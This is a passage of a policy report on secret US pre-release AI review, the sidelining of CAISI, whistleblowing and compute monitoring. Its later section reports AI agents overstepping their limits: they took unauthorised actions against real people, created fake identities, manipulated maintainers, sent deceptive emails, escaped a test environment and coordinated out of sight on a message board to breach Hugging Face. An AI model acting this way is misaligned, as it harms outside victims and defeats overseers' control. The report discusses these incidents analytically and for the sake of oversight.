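5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to have the model next, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix flaws early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although several press accounts say they end with the public release. If the partners had the model for two weeks, the government could have it six weeks before the public.

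The benchmark measures only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any licence or permit requirement. But a developer cannot stop the NSA from assessing its model. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn the result. It also quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

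The label creates no legal duty. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's newest models offline, so a developer has good reason to expect trouble if it declines a review.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably understands hacking tools better than any other part of the government, but it has little practice explaining its decisions to the public. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency that shares responsibility for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. That probably leaves more of the work to the NSA.

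### Rules that only companies could read

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

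The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among them. According to three people familiar with the discussions, cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that joined the process would see the details. That would exclude American allies, members of Congress and outside researchers.

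Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected the following from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing:

- The framework covers models that are closed (the developer does not release the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security. It defines neither of the last two terms clearly.
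- Developers should submit models that are close to launch.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.

The limit on employees addresses a gap, because laboratories often use their best models internally for months before release. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the Hugging Face breach in July. But if developers submit only models that are nearly ready to launch, the limit starts after most of that internal use.

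There is a reasonable case for leaving open-weight models out of the framework. The NSA can test a model that anyone can download without asking permission, and a private review before release would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the best ones. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer rivals whose models seem to have government approval, but they cannot judge how likely this is without reading the unpublished rules.

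People with opposing views on AI policy criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI. The administration did not change course, and CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

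### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The government already had a civilian body for testing AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It tested models before release, by agreement with their developers, and published some of the results. In September 2025, for example, it reported that software agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their data.

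In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order. Testing continued inside the government. The article, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross but did not deny the instruction.

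The Journal also reported that the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The removal is easier to confirm, because Gold and Holmes had already noticed that an announcement about such testing had vanished from the Commerce Department's website.

Members of both parties protested. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House, asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department, asking it to justify the block on publishing and the removal of two of the centre's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls. Both letters repeated press reports, so they are not independent evidence that officials gave the instruction.

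In November the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Journal had described a pause while officials carried out the order, but the framework had been finished for three months by then, so the pause seems to have become the norm.

CAISI has also lost some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the same story, reported that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A small civilian body with its own experts could have been the outside examiner that a secret testing programme needs, but only if it did not answer to the people who run the programme.

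Withholding findings also hurts the United States in its competition with China, which the administration cares about. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones, and for research on their security flaws. A foreign ministry or hospital choosing a model can use such findings only if they are published. Khanna complained that the centre had refused to publish findings about content manipulation by Chinese AI.

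Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### A lawsuit over seven pages

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August it wrote to four agencies asking for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold, according to its *Complaint* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days.

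Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It argued that new frontier models come out every few weeks or months, so a lawsuit at normal speed would produce the rules only after officials had applied them to several more models. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have made the agencies hand over the records by 30 September, with an index explaining anything they held back. California state senator Josh Becker and Justin Hendrix, editor of the online magazine Tech Policy Press, were among those who gave supporting statements.

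In September the two sides struck an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, describes the index:

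| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privilege for internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order with legal discussion, 24 May | 7 | Privilege for internal deliberation |
| 28 messages telling laboratories which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

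The government's reasons for withholding the framework do not fit well with what officials said in August. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The President's order did not classify the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or decided that parts of it would reveal the threshold. They can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision or directs it.

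The privilege for internal deliberation looks weaker still. It protects advice that officials give before a decision, and the Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency cannot use it to withhold the final rules it applies. The White House said the framework was complete. The government's best reply may be that a voluntary arrangement is not a rule, or that the document is a confidential communication with the President.

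The index still showed that by late June officials were telling laboratories which partners could use a covered model, so they were running at least part of the system more than a month before they finished the framework. They cited only the draft order of 24 May as legal authority for the programme, and they withheld that order too. Trump set up GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, under the same order, but the officials listed no terms for joining it.

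A judge may still order the release of some pages. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons.

### What has to stay secret

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued some of the testing has to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. This argument is convincing for the tests themselves. A benchmark of hacking ability contains vulnerable systems and usually working solutions, so publishing it would give attackers worked examples. A benchmark from the NSA might also reveal which flaws the agency knows about in foreign networks.

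Publishing the test would also make its scores unreliable, because models learn from text on the internet, including the answers to tests. If a model could solve 40 percent of the tasks on its own and had memorised the answers to a random 30 percent, it would score 30 percent plus 40 percent of the remaining 70, or 58 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the government would review a model that did not need it. A developer with the test items could also train a model to fail those tasks while keeping its general ability, in order to avoid review.

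Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* nevertheless criticises the classification of the benchmark. Its concern is reasonable, but officials could meet most of it without releasing the live test. School exam boards keep next year's paper secret and still publish the syllabus, the marking rules and old papers. A similar division would work here:

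| Information | Harm from publishing it now | A more open alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and working exploits | High | Publish old items once they are harmless |
| Unfixed flaws that testers find in real software | High | Publish after the maker has fixed them |
| The exact threshold | Moderate | Describe it in words |
| Summary results | Low | Publish when the model comes out |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate | Publish the criteria now and the names after release |
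| Rules of the review | Very low | Publish in full |

The threshold is the hardest of these to judge. A developer that knew the exact score might tune a model to fall just below it, but a description in words would reveal much less. OpenAI already publishes the levels of hacking ability at which it adds safeguards. Without any description, a start-up cannot tell whether its next model is likely to need a review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

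A summary of the government's test results would not help a spy much in choosing which model to steal if it only confirmed what developers already advertise. Anthropic, for example, announced that its Mythos model could exploit software flaws at an unprecedented pace.

The names of trusted partners matter because early access is valuable. A bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can fix its systems sooner, and a security company can sell a better service. Officials who choose the partners in private could reward friends. Allen (2026) makes this argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on Protect Democracy's website, and points to the administration's retaliation against AI companies that limited the use of their technology.

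The government says it is withholding the partners' names because they come from laboratories' confidential customer lists. A better reason is that publishing the list early would show a foreign intelligence service which hospital or bank to break into to reach the model. Neither reason justifies withholding the criteria for choosing partners, and the security reason mostly disappears once the model is public.

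### What others published in the same year

The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same American models, but unlike CAISI it has kept publishing. In August it reported that during cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two. According to Nolan's summary, the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails.

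The report was embarrassing for the institute, which had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. Its researchers admitted they did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. They are now building network controls and live monitoring. Other testers can use these facts to look for the same problem in their own systems, but the facts would not help an attacker break in.

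The UK institute does not publish everything, and it has a reason to be tactful because developers give it access voluntarily. The better comparison is between what it published and what CAISI has published since June. The two bodies used to work in the same way. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including results on hacking tasks. The US government has therefore recently tested models in cooperation with companies and reported the results itself.

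Private organisations were more open than the US government about the most serious AI incident of the year, the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how the agents had escaped their test environment, why its safeguards had failed and what it planned to change. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own findings. They used about 1,300 agent transcripts to show how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and how about 700 had joined the attack.

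At a security conference in Las Vegas, two OpenAI researchers traced the behaviour back to early May, according to Nolan. Agents struggling with their tasks had begun to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository, and the notes gradually turned into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Other laboratories that run many agents at once can now check their own repositories for such notes. By contrast, the operators of Soviet RBMK reactors got no such warning after the Leningrad accident of 1975.

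Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Irregular, the testing firm in Meta's case, could quickly recognise the faulty setup because Anthropic had described the same kind a week earlier.

These investigations have limits. OpenAI decided whom to invite and what to show them, and METR called its investigation brief. The attack also had an outside victim, which made the breach much harder to keep quiet. A company might be far less open about a similar failure that harmed nobody outside the company, without the public knowing. Still, the public learned more about the Hugging Face breach in about six weeks than about the government's review in the five months after the President ordered it.

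Protect Democracy used this contrast in its complaint, arguing that the people working on fixes cannot tell whether the government's review looks for this kind of failure, or whether their fixes duplicate or conflict with secret requirements. Publishing the rules would answer most of these questions without exposing any test items.

### Whistleblowers in the laboratories

When neither the government nor a company discloses a problem, the public depends on employees to report it, which AI companies have not always made easy. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial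 Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many AI risks are not yet illegal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger gets less protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act,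 which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in 2025, would cover many more workers.

Classification would limit whom a laboratory employee could warn about a dangerous model. The government may share classified assessments with some employees, who would need clearances to see them. Suppose one of them learned that a model had passed the NSA's threshold and that her company planned to release it without safeguards. She could not safely tell the California attorney general, whose staff generally have no right to see federal secrets. Telling a journalist could be a crime under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. She would have to go to a cleared official, such as an inspector general or a member of a congressional intelligence committee, who might be the only person outside the programme to learn of the problem.

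Testers lose some whistleblower protection if the work moves from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency. A Commerce Department employee can lawfully warn the press about a serious danger to the public unless a statute or classification forbids it. The main federal whistleblower law does not cover NSA employees, who have separate protection only if they report through approved channels.

Officials could reduce the damage by classifying the technical details and leaving the complaint itself open. This can work, as it did in August 2019, when an intelligence officer used an unclassified letter with a classified appendix to report his concerns about a phone call between President Trump and the president of Ukraine. Six weeks later Congress published nearly all of the complaint. But the acting director of national intelligence had at first withheld it from Congress, and the intelligence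 committees knew to ask for it only because the inspector general told them it existed.

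## Compute monitoring and customer identity checks

The government can review a model before release only if it knows about the model, and the August 2026 framework relies on developers to come forward. To find developers who don't, or to keep a rival state from training powerful models, officials would probably monitor compute, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Instead of laboratory staff, this would put chip buyers and cloud customers under scrutiny, though critics doubt the scrutiny would stop with them.

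### Why chips are easier to watch than files

An inspector can count AI chips and notice that some are missing, as with plutonium. This doesn't work for a model's weights, because anyone with access can copy them and leave the originals in place. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws around 700 watts, so a cluster of 30,000 uses more than 20 megawatts before cooling, and the electricity company knows where it is.

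Counting chips leaves two gaps. A single chip is small enough to smuggle, and a customer can rent chips in another country without moving them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented access abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Most American measures since 2024 try to close one of these gaps.

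### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, a practice known as know your customer (KYC). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers any service that rents out processing power or storage, including free trials. Before opening an account, a provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have to record the IP address and time of each login, and keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

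The proposal exempted Americans, but a provider cannot tell who is American without asking. It therefore required providers to check whether each potential customer, and everyone who ultimately owned the account, was American.

A provider would also have to tell the department when it knew that a foreign person was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. Each year it would report which tools it used to detect such training and how many foreign accounts it had not verified.

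The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, estimated that the rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide largely because officials did not know how many firms resell cloud services. They did not quantify the benefits. The hosting industry's trade group, i2Coalition (2024), objected that the rule would harm internet users around the world who value their privacy. Some commenters on an earlier version warned that skilled hackers would evade the checks.

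That last objection is strong against the identity checks, because a hacker who needs one cheap server for a week can rent it with a stolen identity, while an honest customer in Lisbon has to hand over her login history. It is much weaker against the reports on training, because hardly anyone can spend tens of millions of dollars on compute under a false name. The department could have kept the training reports and dropped most of the identity checks.

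Neither has become law. The policy database AGORA still lists the rule as proposed. According to the legal notes on CustomsMobile, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports on his first day back in office.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's second attempt, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, controlled the chips themselves and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing. Everyone else faced limits, typically about 50,000 advanced chips per country over three years without special authorisation. The rule also put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that wanted approval for large data centres abroad had to meet baseline security obligations, some of which would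 not have applied until January 2026, according to a summary on JD Supra.

The rule applied to governments and companies rather than individuals, so it intruded little on anyone's private life. It caused diplomatic friction, however, because it limited how much computing power friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland could buy. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

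The Commerce Department took a long time to replace the diffusion rule. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. The draft tied the strictness of the licence to the buyer's planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department formally repealed the diffusion rule only on 16 November 2026, in the same document that set out new controls on remote access.

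### Remote access and the bills in Congress

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give a company with a Chinese parent access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how this works:

- The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power that export law uses. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to TechCrunch's arithmetic as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and the other countries under arms embargoes.
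- Chip sellers must keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on who owns its customers. If the centre will not supply them, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping.
- Chips already installed can fall under the rule later if the centre starts renting them to a restricted customer.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips, although American companies operating there can avoid this by filing monthly reports.

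Washington has therefore brought in a customer check after all, which foreign data centres carry out and chip sellers police. It is narrower than the 2024 proposal because it covers the ownership of companies that rent hundreds of chips, but not a student renting one server. *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, had argued that renting out chips suits this kind of control better than selling them, since a cloud company can distinguish between users and cut one off.

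The limit counts the capacity at one data centre or at several linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently get around it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. This would not help much with training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it would work well for running a finished model.

The rule covers cloud services only when sellers ship chips to them, because the Commerce Department does not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department treat it as one where remote use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports. In November Nvidia warned its customers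 about the bill and said it would stop selling to buyers that rent more than half their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism on or around exported chips that shows whether they have reached a forbidden country. Inspections, buyer declarations or signals from the chip could all qualify. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it said it would require some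 cloud customers outside the United States to install its software, which can report chips' locations for government audits.

| Measure | Who would check what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer rule (2024) | American cloud companies identify foreign customers | Proposed, never final |
| AI diffusion rule (2025) | Exporters apply limits by country | Never enforced, now repealed |
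| Remote access rule (2026) | Foreign data centres establish who owns large customers | In effect, open for comment until January |
| Remote Access Security Act | The Commerce Department licenses remote use | Passed the House, not the Senate |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters or buyers show where chips are | Agreed for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies may report suspected misuse | Introduced in June |

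The last entry is *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent the Chip Security Act needed gave it at the start of December. The act is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion bill in the same package, also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese firms.

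### How far a compute threshold reaches

Rules for monitoring large training runs need a size threshold. President Biden's 2023 order set it at 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million in chip rental. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak, and rents for $2 an hour, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Perhaps a few dozen organisations in the world would spend that much on a single run. They already negotiate contracts with their suppliers and have lawyers to fill in forms, so monitoring them costs little and doesn't intrude on anyone's private life.

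The trouble is that training gets cheaper. RAND's figures on algorithmic progress imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls almost threefold each year. Taking the rate as exactly threefold, with chip prices unchanged, the same capability costs:

| Years later | Operations needed | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million | 28,900 |
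| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.1 million | 1,070 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million | 360 |

After four years, a medium-sized company, a university department with a good grant, or a wealthy individual could pay for the run. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would miss all of them. To keep monitoring everyone who could build the same model, the government would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 81.

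The November rule on remote access has the same problem. A company with 750 chips of this kind would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but with the methods available four years later, it could match the result in about seven weeks without exceeding the limit.

These estimates could be too high or too low. They leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run, and the average rate of progress may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. But chips also get cheaper, and developers can now improve a model greatly after its main training run, or by letting it reason for longer when it answers. A count of training operations captures less of what makes a model dangerous than it did in 2023. This is a reason to prefer tests of ability, like the one in Executive Order 14409, but a test works only on a model the government already knows about.

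### Must monitoring spread to everyone?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. A few people in any large population would want to cause one, so some cities would be destroyed every year.

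Bostrom hypothesized that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its ability to police individuals or to govern itself globally. In his extreme example of such policing, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would analyze the recordings and flag suspicious behavior to a human officer. He did not propose building this system now, and he warned that it could be abused. But he thought a society without one might not survive if such capabilities emerged.

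Suppose 20 organisations can build an AI model capable of mass killing, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The yearly risk is about 0.2 percent. If 20,000 organisations can build the model and each is just as careful, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 percent. These probabilities are invented, but any fixed chance per actor gives an alarming total once there are enough actors. On this argument, the government must then watch ever smaller actors, down to private people with computers at home.

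Ayres's reasoning about plutonium applies here too. The problem is worse for AI in one way, because the number of people who can afford a given training run keeps growing, while a plutonium economy would have had a roughly fixed number of sites to guard.

A threshold on training runs cannot confine a capability on its own, however low officials set it. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, and downloading one costs almost nothing, so a person who wants a capability does not have to wait four years for training to become cheap. A government determined to confine a capability would have to stop its release as well as its training, and then look for copies on private machines.

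### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept much of this reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policy should not aim at non-proliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcing the limits would take unprecedented international coordination and intrusive control over research and computing.

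They also think that success would be dangerous. If only a few companies could offer powerful models, much of society would depend on the same systems, and a single flaw or break-in could affect everyone at once. Concentrated power would also be easier to abuse.

Their alternative is resilience, which means reducing the harm a capability can do once many people have it. Defences against misuse should mostly protect the targets of attacks. A model cannot detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can detect that the same message went to ten thousand strangers. Software makers can use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do. These defences do not require identifying who trained the model.

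Several replies to Narayanan and Kapoor have some force:

- Some attacks are much easier to launch than to stop. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes many months even in an emergency.
- Resilience takes time to build. Lennart Heim and colleagues have pointed out that the organisations with the most compute usually reach a new capability first, which gives society a period in which to prepare before it spreads. Monitoring the leaders would tell defenders that the period had begun.
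- Resilience can require identity checks of its own. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, can screen orders and customers for signs of a biological weapon.

The second reply suggests a way to avoid Bostrom's progression. A government could keep the number of people under watch small by raising its threshold as the frontier advanced, so that it always watched the 20 or so largest developers. It would rely on defences built in the meantime against older capabilities. The drawback is that thousands of people would have any capability that became cheap before society had defended against it.

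That tradeoff is probably acceptable for hacking, because most of the flaws a 2026 model can find should be fixed by 2030. It may not be acceptable for biological weapons, where the best response is probably to control the materials. DNA synthesis companies are few and their customers are mostly laboratories, so checking them intrudes on far fewer people than checking everyone with a computer.

Combining the two approaches is now fairly common. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends work on verifying what AI developers do alongside work on resilience. It requires every measure to avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. This test is useful but hard for surveillance to meet, because a system that monitors 20 companies can usually be extended to 2,000 by changing one number.

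### Watching who trains and watching what people ask

Monitoring compute shows how many chips a company ran and for how long, while monitoring the use of a finished model shows what people typed into it. That can include medical worries, legal trouble and half-formed political opinions, and it covers hundreds of millions of people rather than a few dozen firms. Proposals for "AI monitoring" often don't specify which kind, and the case for monitoring compute does little to support monitoring use.

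Laboratories already do a good deal of the second themselves. Automated classifiers scan requests for signs of weapons work or hacking, and staff can review flagged conversations. In the past two years they have added identity checks for some users:

- Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations that want some of its advanced models through its programming interface to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.
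- In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, under which security professionals verify their identity to use its models for defensive work that the safeguards might otherwise block.
- In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its service, such as China.

These identity checks are less intrusive than a general identity rule because they apply only to a narrow range of abilities, so an unverified user can still ask for help with a spreadsheet. Without the checks, the laboratories would probably have to deny those abilities to everyone, including the people who defend hospitals from hackers.

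Identity checks are also easy to evade. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models as training data for their own models. This is only Anthropic's version of events, but it is consistent with what commenters had told the Commerce Department about determined attackers. Requiring identity documents would have made the scheme more expensive but might not have prevented it, because people sell access to verified accounts.

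Identity checks introduced for one purpose can also serve another. After being ordered to cut off foreign users in June, Anthropic switched its new models off for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. A company that held every user's passport details could have cut off foreigners and kept Americans online. Some people would count that as an improvement, but it would also make such orders easier to issue, and any agency with a subpoena could obtain the records. Laboratories could limit this by confirming a user's identity through an outside service and storing only the result.

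### What banks learned about knowing their customers

Banks have identified and reported on their customers for decades, so they provide the best evidence of what a KYC duty achieves at scale. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress later made them report suspicious activity, and required formal customer identification programmes after the September 2001 attacks. The Commerce Department took the term "Customer Identification Program" for its cloud proposal from these rules.

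In fiscal year 2023, banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. Most of the cash reports are routine. The government has not raised the $10,000 cash threshold since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth nearly $80,000 in today's money. Inflation has brought more and more ordinary people under a rule that originally caught very few. Falling training costs would likewise bring more ordinary users under a fixed compute limit whenever officials tried to keep up with old capabilities.

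There is dispute over how much the authorities use these reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members about 2017. Their systems produced about 16 million alerts, which led staff to file some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. That figure may understate use, because the banks had an interest in a low number and agents can search the database of reports without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office found that 72 percent of the investigators it surveyed at six federal agencies had used such reports between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because a small share of millions of reports can help many investigators.

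The checks seem to have little effect on crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities around the world seized less than 1 percent of laundered money. The checks may also deter some laundering, but nobody knows how much.

The 19 banks employed 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion a year, or roughly $3,750 for each suspicious activity report. The accountability office estimated the direct cost at 11 banks of various sizes at between 0.4 and 2.4 percent of operating expenses, with smaller banks generally spending a larger share. Small cloud companies could also expect to spend a larger share than big ones. Despite the industry's spending, TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges that included failing to monitor most of its transactions over several years, and paid about $3 billion.

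Customers whom banks wrongly exclude are the hardest to count. Banks will drop some innocent customers because they fear fines for keeping risky ones and face none for dropping innocent ones. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banking, such as delayed transfers or refused accounts. Some of these decisions were surely justified. Customers often cannot find out why they were excluded, because banks are not allowed to reveal that they have reported someone.

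Banks' experience supports a duty to check a few very large customers much better than a duty to check everyone. A careful review costs $3,750 a case, which is negligible for a customer renting $139 million of compute but more than six years of fees from a customer paying $50 a month. If a cloud rule did cover small customers, it should at least require a reason for any refusal and a way to appeal.

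### Checks designed to reveal little

Engineers have proposed ways to confirm one fact about a chip or a training run while revealing almost nothing else. If these methods work, they could, like spiked plutonium, make some monitoring unnecessary.

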